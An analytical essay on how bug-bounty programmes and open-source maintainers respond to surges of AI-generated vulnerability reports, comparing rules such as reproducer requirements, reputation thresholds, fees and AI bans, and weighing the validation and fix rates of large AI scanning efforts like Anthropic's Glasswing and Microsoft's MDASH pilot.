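Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, had stopped paying for bug reports by 22 April 2026. In an email to past reporters, which a researcher using the name ph00lt0 posted in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*, Nextcloud said generic AI reports made good ones hard to identify. It still fixes validly reported bugs and credits the reporters, and it hopes to resume payment once it can reliably filter out low-effort reports.

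Ending payment removes the chance for careless senders to profit from low-effort reports, but it also takes income from skilled senders, who may spend weeks on a single flaw. Senders have little to evade, since those who want a CVE can keep sending reports and those who want money can use the same tool on a project that still pays.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports of flaws in curl, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026 for a different reason. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. The fund paid only for flaws that maintainers had already fixed and published. Invented reports took up maintainers' time before that stage but never earned anything from the fund, so the pause is evidence that projects lack capacity for repairs, not that they receive too many invented reports.

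The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. If fixing bugs is now the bottleneck, giving projects the larger share would address the problem more directly than paying nobody. HackerOne said it was reconsidering the fund's structure and incentives.

Node.js had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 and lost them with the pause. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no bounty budget of its own. The project still takes reports on HackerOne. Because it stopped paying without changing platforms, comparing its report counts before and after the pause would be a better test of how payment affects the number of reports than curl's record.

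### Requiring a reproducer or a merged patch

Since August 2022, Google has paid people who report flaws in its open-source projects, such as the programming language Go. The programme paid out more than $327,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Its rules distinguish product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself, from supply-chain flaws, which would let an attacker tamper with the software before users receive it. In *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, Rudra (2026) described three changes to the programme.

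| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Reports of memory corruption in the two most important groups of projects need a reproducer that works with an existing OSS-Fuzz target, or a patch that maintainers have merged |
| April 2026 | No money or credit for product vulnerabilities in standard and low-priority projects |
| 1 October 2026 | No new reports of product vulnerabilities in any project |

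Supply-chain reports remain open and pay up to $31,337.

In March, Google made its existing request for proof stricter, but someone who found a flaw with AI could still report it with the right evidence. Google had already asked for a working proof of concept in its 2025 rules. Some press accounts described the March change as a ban on AI. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the sentence it quoted, Google said only that "we will now require higher-quality proof".

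Google can check such a reproducer by running the fuzz target on it. If nothing crashes, the claim fails, however convincing the text is. Requiring an existing target also stops reporters from writing a new one that crashes an internal function by passing it values that no real program would.

The rule adds little work for an honest reporter if a target reaches the faulty code. Often no target does, as with most of GStreamer's code. The reporter then has to get a patch merged, which takes longer and can reveal the flaw before users have the fix. Requiring a patch also moves the first check from Google's reward team to the project's maintainers. A careless sender could exploit this route by having AI write a small, correct patch for a harmless bug. The merged patch would show that a maintainer thought the change worthwhile, but not that an attacker could have used the bug.

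The March rule also covered only memory corruption. Senders could presumably still provide less proof for the other flaws the programme accepted, such as insecure code examples in documentation. The rule evidently didn't reduce the load enough, since Google stopped taking product reports six months later. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

In the meantime, Google suggests its Patch Rewards Program, which pays $100 to $15,000 for patches that have stayed in a project for a month. This rewards people for fixing bugs instead of finding them, though somebody still has to review the patches.

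Nextcloud asks for weaker proof. According to heise online's *Due to AI*, it accepts AI-assisted reports only if the sender has checked them by hand and can support them with screenshots. This takes an honest reporter a few minutes. But a maintainer can't use a screenshot to reproduce a crash, and screenshots are easy to fake, as the invented debugger session sent to curl in 2025 suggests.

### Chrome's preference for short reports

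Google runs a separate reward programme for its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), by March the team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google kept the programme open but changed what it pays for. It now prefers reports that are "concise, containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google's own tools can now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so the company has less need for long descriptions.

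Sorting one of these reports by hand used to take 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. Software now rejects spam and duplicates, runs the reproducer on the affected systems, and adds a severity rating. It then assigns the bug to a developer, who can correct the rating. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month. A short report with a reproducer suits this system because software can test the reproducer, whereas a person would have to read a report that argues its case over several pages.

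The programme already favoured reports with proof before the surge. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a report is actionable only if it contains enough evidence to confirm the bug, such as a small test case. When several people report the same bug, the earliest actionable report counts as the first. A person therefore can't claim the reward by quickly reporting a suspicion and leaving someone else to prove it. This rule matters more now that many people find the same flaws within days of each other.

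Honest reporters have to do more work for less money. The base reward for a memory-safety bug is now $500, with more for bugs that attackers can reach and exploit. Researchers cited by SecurityWeek say some rewards are a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. The rule is hardest on people who find a real flaw by reading code but can't trigger it reliably. A careless reporter can attach an invented reproducer, but this wastes little of people's time if a machine runs it first.

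Chrome may have been able to stay open because it is one product with one testing system. Google's open-source programme covers many unrelated projects, which are much harder to test automatically. A volunteer project can adopt Chrome's rule without its software, but a maintainer then has to run each stranger's code on an isolated machine.

### Limiting new accounts

Node.js received over 30 vulnerability reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than its security team could handle. It responded by requiring reporters to have a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0 (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Signal measures the quality of a person's past reports.

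People below the threshold could still contact the team on Slack, a chat service. Newcomers without a Signal could send a limited number of reports until the project withdrew this exception on 19 February. It gave no reason, but anyone with a bad record could have used the exception by opening a new account.

Before reporting a bug, an honest newcomer now has to contact a volunteer on Slack or earn a record with other projects, which then have to judge the newcomer's early reports. If every project on HackerOne adopted the same rule, nobody new could earn a Signal.

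The rule also relies on other projects having judged past reports correctly. Sintonen suspected that some projects had paid for false reports, which would presumably have improved the sender's record. A careless report can also come from an account with an honest history. The person who sent curl the invented WebSocket flaw in 2023 had a decent reputation.

### Charging a fee

A project could ask for a deposit and refund it if the report turns out to be right. With a $500 reward and a $25 deposit, a reporter would make money on average only if the report had at least about a 5% chance of acceptance, so sending reports with a 1% chance would lose money. If the project pays no rewards, though, a reporter who is 90% sure of a flaw would lose $2.50 on average by reporting it.

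The rule for refunding a deposit could matter more than its size. In the spring of 2026, about 15% of curl's reports described vulnerabilities and 43% described ordinary bugs. If curl had refunded deposits only for vulnerabilities, reporters would have lost about 85% of their deposits, including many for reports of real bugs. If it had refunded deposits for any real problem, they would have lost about 42%. Either way, maintainers would gain financially from rejecting reports and would have to deal with reporters who wanted their money back.

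A fee also shuts out people who can't easily make international payments. Sanctions could have this effect, as Google's 2025 rules exclude people in several sanctioned countries, including Iran and Cuba. A reporter who doesn't want to pay can publish the flaw instead, and a careless sender may send reports to another project.

### Banning AI-made reports

Some maintainers at GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux, forbid AI-generated text in reports. Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, asked them in June to change this policy, and later argued in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that they might as well ban all vulnerability reports, because the overwhelming majority now come from AI.

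Careless senders can easily lie about using AI, as curl found when it required reporters to declare it, so only honest senders have to rewrite the whole report or give up.

Defenders of the ban reply that a person who has understood a report should be able to rewrite it. Catanzaro gives the example of someone who would have to spend months rewriting reports after finding 100 security bugs in a GNOME project. At half an hour each, the rewriting would take 50 hours, or ten weeks for a volunteer with five spare hours a week. Catanzaro expects most such people to move on to another project or publish the findings elsewhere.

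Maintainers who want a ban still have a legitimate complaint. Catanzaro concedes that AI reports are usually too long, often exaggerate severity and sometimes contain fake call stacks. But a project can deal with length directly, as Chrome does, without asking who wrote the text. Limiting reports to one paragraph and a reproducer would require much less work from an honest sender than a full rewrite, and a maintainer could enforce the limit at a glance.

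### Why Google and curl described their reports differently

Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", when it closed its programme to product reports (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). But in the same month, Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone from curl since the spring, and Catanzaro found that most of the AI reports GNOME received in 2026 were pretty good.

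Much of the conflict may come from differing definitions. In March, Google complained about invented explanations, but also about genuine coding mistakes with little effect on security. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of buffer overflows in code that the program never reaches. Stenberg would call such a report an ordinary bug, not slop. If "not valid" means "not a vulnerability that qualifies", Google's description also fits curl, where about 85% of reports in the spring were not vulnerabilities. Google may also count a report as invalid if it lacks the proof required since March, in which case the stricter rule would have raised the invalid share.

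Some coverage exaggerated the conflict. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reported that most of the submissions were slop containing hallucinated data, but Google did not mention slop or hallucination in its October statement.

Payment may explain part of the difference. Until October, Google offered up to $7,500 for a product vulnerability, while curl had paid nothing since January. Nextcloud is a closer comparison because it used HackerOne, as curl did. In April, Nextcloud still paid bounties and couldn't cope with low-quality reports. By then curl had stopped paying and no longer saw slop as a problem. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, received more than four times its usual number of submissions over three weeks in March, most of them false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

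These cases fit the payment explanation but don't prove it. "Low-quality" is a looser term than "slop", and Nextcloud's software is very different from curl's. Node.js is harder to interpret because it paid bounties throughout 2025. HackerOne's figures showed no sharp rise in its reports over most of that year, but the project wrote that low-quality reports had been increasing for years. Both could be true if poor reports replaced good ones, or if most of the growth came in the last weeks of December.

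Google and curl may also attract different reporters. A person can run one tool over Google's many repositories without knowing much about any of them, while people who choose curl may know it better. But curl was just as famous in 2025, when about a fifth of its reports were slop. For this to explain the difference, curl's reporters would have had to change within months, and curl's decision to stop paying for reports is one thing that could have changed them.

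Definitions are the most likely main reason, since curl's figures would support a statement much like Google's. Payment probably also brought Google more poor reports. Google could test these explanations by publishing how many of the rejected reports described a real mistake in the code, and whether reports about its less important projects fell after it stopped paying for them in April.

### What a project owes the people who report

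Open-source maintainers are normally free to ignore suggestions, but Valsorda used to teach new members of the Go security team that vulnerability reports were an exception. Reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret while the team prepared a fix, so the team owed them a quick reply, an investigation, progress updates and credit.

Valsorda now thinks the reasons for this exchange no longer hold. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models as outside researchers, so the knowledge and the secrecy are both less valuable. Valsorda also thinks a security inbox contains about as much noise as a model's raw output. Outsiders can help separate real flaws from false ones only if the team already trusts them.

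curl's figures roughly support this. The team confirmed 15–16% of its reports in the spring and 11% of the findings from Anthropic's scanner in November, when its standard was stricter. The success of Aisle, whose staff stood behind its findings, fits the exception for people a team trusts.

However, the argument works only for projects that actually scan their own code. A team that ignores its inbox and runs no scans will learn about fewer flaws. Thorough scans can also be expensive. Contrast Security projected that scanning one large application would cost at least $43,000. A volunteer project may be unable to repeat the search that led to a subtle flaw, so a report of that flaw is still valuable. Valsorda concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. Even then, long searches would still cost money.

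Stenberg won't ignore AI reports, because many describe real flaws and he feels responsible for curl's users. Valsorda agrees that the duty to reporters always came from a duty to users. They differ more about whether reading reports is the best use of a maintainer's time. Days before writing the article, Valsorda had argued that curl's pause in July went too far. In the article, Valsorda still felt that dropping a security report was wrong but could no longer find an argument that handling reports was the best way to protect users.

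Whether restricting reports makes users safer depends on how a team uses the time it saves. If the team scans its own code and fixes what it finds, users might be safer. But it might miss a serious flaw like the one Anthropic reported to curl in September, unless its own scan also finds it.

Catanzaro agrees with Valsorda that projects need to scan their own code, but puts more weight on outside reports. Catanzaro calls reporting "a public service, not an obligation", so every extra demand on reporters could drive them away. Catanzaro proposes that GNOME stop depending on projects that keep a ban on AI-generated vulnerability reports and require those projects to leave its code-hosting site.

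GNOME has good reason to care whether the maintainers of its dependencies will consider reports of real flaws. But the proposal wouldn't give overworked maintainers more time, and a project could comply by accepting reports and never reading them. Maintainers could more realistically promise to run any simple reproducer that comes with a short explanation, and state publicly that they may not answer other reports. Some reports of real flaws would go unread, especially when the flaws are hard to reproduce, but reporters would know in advance what evidence to provide.

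## Large AI scans: who checks the findings and who repairs them

A company that scans hundreds of projects has the resources to check its findings before sending them, which few individual reporters do. The large programmes differ in how much they check and whether they help with repairs.

### From a candidate finding to a report

Suppose a company uses a model to scan a library that opens image files. The model flags code that takes a picture's width from the file and sets aside memory for it without checking whether the number is too large. At this point, this is only a candidate finding.

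Other AI agents then try to refute the suspicion, for example by looking for an earlier check that already rejects large widths. A different model may catch the first one's mistake, although similar models can miss the same errors. MDASH, the scanning system described in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), divides its work among more than 100 specialised agents running on several models.

If the suspicion survives, the system builds the library in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash can do no damage, and opens an image with an enormous width. A crash proves the bug is real, but many flaws don't cause crashes. To demonstrate a missing permission check in a web application, a script would have to show one user reading another's data, and somebody might still have to decide whether the application was meant to allow it.

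The system next looks for duplicates, since the same unchecked width may cause crashes in several functions. A person then reproduces the problem, rates its severity, checks whether the project has already fixed it and gives the maintainers enough detail to repair it safely. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, each of Anthropic's reports still needed this human work in May 2026. Anthropic may also attach a patch.

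The last step is to send the reports at a pace the maintainers can manage. Anthropic considers a finding's severity and how many reports the maintainers already have. Even so, some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

Software can do most of the searching, reproducing and comparing. Judging severity is harder to automate because it depends on how people use the program. For example, Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long sequences of tasks. Claude Mythos rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it only 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

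An outside human expert can also misjudge severity. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and the maintainers settled on medium. Maintainers therefore have to assess severity even when a professional has already done so. They also have to decide whether to accept a patch and when to release it.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and its public figures cover only those scans. As KIberblick pointed out, the figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

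Anthropic published these totals for 2 November 2026. The percentages are calculated from them.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31% of those judged valid |
| Reported without independent review | 3,225 | – |
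| All reported | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The 94.2% applies only to the findings the firms reviewed. Nobody outside Anthropic had independently checked the other 31,590, and a smaller share of them may be valid, because the company prioritizes findings it considers critical or high severity. Echo, a software supply-chain company, raised the same objection to May's figure of 90.8%. Based on the reviewed findings alone, anywhere from 16% to 99% of all candidates could be valid.

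Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Between 22 May and 2 November, the list of candidates grew by about 640 a week, while the firms reviewed about 190 a week. At that pace, they would need about three years to review the remaining candidates, even if the scans stopped.

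Reporting valid findings is also a bottleneck. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after their review. Some of the other 4,147 findings were bugs that people had already reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix, which still count as valid. Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many of the others.

Maintainers then had 4,458 reported findings without a known patch. If the firms could review everything, most of the valid findings would probably wait for a maintainer instead of a reviewer.

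### VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, with one entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text.

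This does not prove that the finding is correct or show when Anthropic made it. The dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down by status.

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
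| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". It noted that since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. It also thought that so many duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on the 94.2%.

Comparing the 217 fixes with all the candidates is unfair, because maintainers can't fix bugs that nobody has told them about. Those fixes are 0.6% of the candidates but 4% of the reported findings, and the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard are 12% of the reported findings. Poireault's article wrongly described all the entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, even though most of the findings Anthropic had reported had not been independently checked.

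The duplicates do not count against the 94.2% either, because that rate measures whether the firms found a real bug, and a bug listed twice is still real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that is the same bug as another of the company's own findings. An entry that repeats an outsider's report counts as withdrawn. These definitions conflict with VulnCheck's explanation of the duplicates, which was that outsiders had found the same bugs while Anthropic's findings waited.

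Anthropic discovered that many findings it had already reported were duplicates of its other findings. In early October, it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. By 2 November, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, it counted only 3,225 reports sent without independent review. If the two counts cover the same kinds of reports, roughly a third of the earlier ones repeated another finding or should not have gone out. Deduplication had failed on a large scale, and maintainers may have spent time discovering that two reports described the same bug.

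VulnCheck was right that findings can become outdated while they wait to be reported. In September, Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models that found the bugs.

### Whether "marked fixed" lags behind real fixes

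Anthropic publishes two counts of repairs, one on the dashboard and one in the ledger. The dashboard counts a finding as patched when maintainers have released a fix since the report, whether or not they replied. The ledger has its own "fixed" status. Garrity noticed in September that the two counts differed, and the difference has since grown.

| Date | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed, in the ledger |
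|---|---|---|
| Late May to early June 2026 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September 2026 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November 2026 | 629 | 217 |

Between September and November, the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger gained 15. The ledger is therefore a poor guide to how fast maintainers repair bugs, and VulnCheck's figure of 15 fixes in two months is almost certainly far too low. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Since a published CVE usually comes with a fix, this also suggests that the ledger is missing fixes, although some of those CVEs may come from work outside it.

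Anthropic has not explained the gap. One possible reason is its disclosure policy, under which, according to Garrity, it waits 45 days after a patch before publication. If the ledger listed a finding as fixed only after this wait, the newest patches would be missing. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, about eight weeks before the November update. With only a 45-day delay, at least that many would have been listed as fixed by November, unless Anthropic extended the wait for many of them.

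The dashboard's count could also be too low or too high. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to find the patch. In May, Anthropic said it was probably undercounting for this reason, according to SecurityWeek. But the count includes any fix that came after the bug report, so it may include bugs that maintainers fixed because someone else had also reported them.

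Maintainers are still fixing the findings, but reports are arriving faster than patches. Since May, the dashboard's count has grown by a little over 20 patches a week, while the number of reported findings has grown by about 150 a week. Some delay is normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before publication, and many of the reports were recent. eWeek's article gave an average of about two weeks to fix a serious bug, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the other 455.

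Even with the more favourable figures, repairs are falling further behind reports. Anthropic acknowledged in May that Mythos was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", although it considered its pace of disclosure relatively slow.

### How OSS Scanner moves the checking to maintainers

Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, which it opened to projects on 8 October 2026. Maintainers who enrol agree to receive findings that no person has checked.

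*OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scanning service that maintainers ask to join through a public repository. Anthropic confirms by hand that they run the project. The maintainers supply the address of the code, a contact and a file that tells a computer how to build the program. Anthropic's models scan the code on a machine without internet access, and AI agents check the results. The maintainers then get a bundle of reports by email, each with an explanation and a reproducer. Where possible, a report also identifies the change that introduced the bug and proposes a patch.

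The service is free, and a project can pause or leave at any time. Maintainers have no deadline for fixing an unchecked finding. If Anthropic later confirms the finding by hand, they have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details.

Anthropic tested an early version on 97 findings rated critical or high, from 48 projects. The testers who normally check its reports judged 85 good enough for a regular report. Another 11 were real but duplicates, and one was false. A maintainer of wolfSSL, an encryption library, said that 72 of the project's 74 reports were valid and that five became CVEs. Similarly, 91% of the findings in curl described real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The scanner evidently produces few false findings, but the maintainers of each project still had to pick out five vulnerabilities from dozens of reports.

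Cornelißen pointed out that Anthropic's sample covered only the two highest severity levels and that the testers worked for Anthropic. At the time, nobody had published accuracy figures for the less serious findings, which may take up most of a maintainer's time. curl's results, published a month later, provided some of those figures, because Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, used to need 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a fix, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had reported without independent review would take 1,600 to 3,200 hours to read and understand.

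However, a prior human check would not have saved most of those hours. If about 94 of every 100 findings are valid, reviewers can spare the maintainers only six false ones, and somebody on the project still has to read the rest. Reviewers can also remove duplicates, correct the severity and shorten the text, which may help more. But Anthropic's human check may affect maintainers' workload most by slowing the flow of reports, and OSS Scanner removes that limit.

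There is a good case for sending maintainers unchecked findings when a project can cope with them. Users benefit if the maintainers learn of a serious flaw weeks earlier, and a finding with a working reproducer is quick to confirm. Many maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. Stenberg thought that if curl had not joined, other people with similar tools would probably have found the same bugs and reported them separately. One bundle from one sender is easier to compare and schedule than dozens of reports from strangers.

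Cornelißen objected that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library that two people maintain after work has to wait until Anthropic's reviewers reach it, no matter how many other programs depend on it. That is a real problem, but sending the two maintainers a large bundle of unchecked reports would not solve it, because they need somebody to do part of the work.

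The service's terms also make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. Maintainers must keep a report secret until they have fixed the flaw. Stenberg nonetheless filed curl's 45 findings as public issues, in line with curl's policy on minor flaws, so Anthropic may allow exceptions.

Cornelißen also worried that without a deadline, a serious finding could get lost in a large bundle and nobody would ask about it. A deadline for every unchecked report would be unfair to volunteers. Anthropic could instead check the few findings that Claude rates critical or high and send a reminder about those that turn out to be real. Its reviewers would then spend their time on the reports that could do the most harm if missed.

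### Programmes that do more before or after reporting

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried a more selective approach in a pilot with six open-source projects, including ImageMagick, the web server Caddy and the Java networking library Netty. All six were already receiving support from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out a specific solution for each before contacting the maintainers privately. Wolf and Cochran (2026) wrote in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that this reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

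The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. If that means two working days for one person, the checks took about 96 hours in total, or one hour per report. If all seven researchers spent two days on every project, they took about 670 hours, or nearly seven hours per report. Either amount of time could be well worth it for the maintainers, who would otherwise have had to go through the raw findings.

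Trail of Bits runs a programme called Patch the Planet that contributes repairs as well as reports. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) gave the programme's first public results in June. Trail of Bits staff had opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues, and projects had closed 19 of the issues with a fix. The totals leave out most private reports, so they probably underrepresent serious flaws.

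For python.org, Trail of Bits added an automatic check for mistakes in the scripts that build and test the project, and fixed everything the check flagged. Such a check can prevent later mistakes of the same kind, which a single bug report can't do.

The table compares these programmes with Glasswing and two smaller cases. KIberschutz is a scanning service run by the founder of KIberblick, who checks each finding before reporting it and includes evidence.

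| Programme | Findings | Sent to maintainers | Fixed | Time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, to 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 findings, 680 projects | 629 (12%) | – |
| MDASH pilot, to 15 November | Thousands | 99 reports, 6 projects | 55 (56%) | About two days per project |
| Patch the Planet, to June | – | 51 public issues and 64 pull requests | 19 issues (37%) | – |
| KIberschutz | 120 | 120 reports, 15 projects | About 96 (80%) | – |
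| OSS Scanner at curl, to 18 November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 45 reports, 1 project | 30 (67%) | None by a person before sending |

The programmes with human checks have higher fix rates than Glasswing as a whole, but the checks may not be the main reason. curl fixed two-thirds of its findings within two weeks, although nobody had checked them beforehand. Its maintainers had asked for the scan and worked hard on the results. The six projects in the MDASH pilot had also agreed to take part. Many of the 680 projects that Anthropic contacted had not asked for reports, like the kernel developers who receive them from syzbot.

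The MDASH pilot sent each project more reports than Glasswing did, an average of about 17 compared with seven or eight. The six projects got a short list that someone had confirmed, with a suggested fix for each flaw. A fairer test would send checked and unchecked findings to similar projects at random, then compare both the repairs and the maintainers' hours.

GitHub and Microsoft could also describe the findings they discarded. If most of the thousands of findings were false or duplicates, the pilot lost little by leaving them out. If many were real but minor, somebody else may later report them to the same maintainers. A researcher with two days for a project could also wrongly dismiss a serious flaw, as a human reviewer did with the Android driver bug that EVIDENT later caught.

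A Netty maintainer in the pilot said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on the maintainers' limited time. The gap between the 55 fixes and the 14 in a release supports this. Even with good reports and suggested solutions, maintainers have to test a change, merge it and prepare a release before it protects anyone.

### Whether a machine-written patch saves work

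A patch saves the maintainer time if checking it and dealing with its mistakes takes less time than writing the fix from scratch. Suppose a fix takes two hours to write and a proposed patch takes 45 minutes to review. If the patch is wrong, the maintainer loses the 45 minutes and still has to write the fix. On average, such patches save time if fewer than 62.5% of them are wrong.

This assumes that the maintainer notices every wrong patch. If one in ten wrong patches goes unnoticed and leads to 20 hours of later work, patches have to be wrong less than 33% of the time to be worth reviewing. The limit is also 33% if the maintainer catches every mistake but the fix would take only 30 minutes to write and the patch takes 20 minutes to review.

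A model's patch therefore saves little time on a small repair. Stenberg's team can usually fix a confirmed problem quickly, and a patch does not shorten the hours spent deciding whether the problem matters. A patch could save much more time on a difficult repair, but a model is probably also more likely to get that repair wrong.

curl's experience with the 45 findings was mixed. Several came with patches, and some of these were almost exactly what the code needed. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The patch for the finding that had the problem backwards would have made curl vulnerable, so a maintainer can't merge a patch just because it comes with a plausible explanation. Anthropic's terms for OSS Scanner likewise warn that a proposed patch may be incomplete or may break something.

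Automatic tests catch only some of these mistakes. In the image library, a patch could stop the crash by refusing every picture wider than 1,000 pixels. The reproducer would no longer trigger the crash, and the project's tests would pass if none used a wider picture, but users could no longer open most of their photographs. A patch could also add the check in one function but leave the same mistake in another.

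METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested how well automatic checks predict whether a maintainer would merge a patch. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix real problems from open-source projects and a program tests the results. Maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed those tests, along with some of the original human fixes for comparison, and would not have merged many of the AI patches.

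In a small additional check of 27 problems, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A project can therefore save time by discarding patches that fail its tests, but a person still has to review those that pass. Newer models may write better patches than the ones METR studied, and the results may differ for security fixes because SWE-bench problems are mostly ordinary bugs.

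People also make mistakes in repairs. At least 4.1% of the fixes for bugs that syzbot reported corrected an earlier fix. But a person who proposes a change can usually explain why it is right, respond to the reviewer's objections and revise it. If a patch arrives in an automated email, the maintainer has to do all of this unless the sender also assigns somebody to see it through. A project with two volunteers may benefit more from that person's time than from the patch.

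## How to tell when reviewers are overloaded

An overloaded team can keep its queue short by reading reports less carefully or by leaving people without an answer. A project therefore has to look at several signs at once to tell whether its reviewers are coping.

### Six ways review can fail

| Failure | What to measure | Evidence from software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Age of the reports still open | Documented |
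| Silence | Share of reports with no human reply after, say, 30 days | Documented |
| Shifting standard | Share of verdicts that change when someone re-rates old reports without seeing the first verdict | Documented at curl, but nobody has measured its size |
| True reports dismissed | Share of the valid reports that the team rejects | Mostly inferred |
| Other work crowded out | Age of ordinary bug reports and proposed changes | Documented at curl, from its maintainers' accounts |
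| People leaving | Number of active reviewers, and the busiest one's share of the reviews | Documented, though the causes are harder to establish |

Delay is the easiest sign of overload to measure, because every bug tracker records dates. The time taken to close reports is a poor measure of it, since that leaves out reports that are still open. Reports and patches that get no reply need a separate count, because their senders don't know whether to keep waiting, whereas someone who is told that a fix will take three months can plan around it.

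Several of these signs can improve while review gets worse. If a team starts rejecting every report that doesn't convince it within a minute, the queue disappears, every reporter gets an answer, and the maintainers have time for other work again. The team could find the problem only by counting the valid reports it dismissed, which projects rarely do.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as AI slop in the title or with a label. It found 1,786 in 76 projects. The rejected ones stayed open for a median of six and a half hours, which could mean that the maintainers were efficient or careless.

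Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of these verdicts. Most of these came from the two projects with by far the most flagged changes: transformers, a machine-learning library, and Click, a Python package for building command-line programs. Based on the study's totals, maintainers left about 46% of the flagged changes in those two projects unexplained, compared with 10% in the other 74.

Overload would produce this pattern, and Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue. But a project may also have a policy of not answering slop, or its maintainers may discuss it elsewhere, and two projects are too few to tell which explanation is right.

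### Experiments on rare targets

If most reports are false, reviewers may start to miss the true ones. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects and varied how often one was present.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed |
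|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

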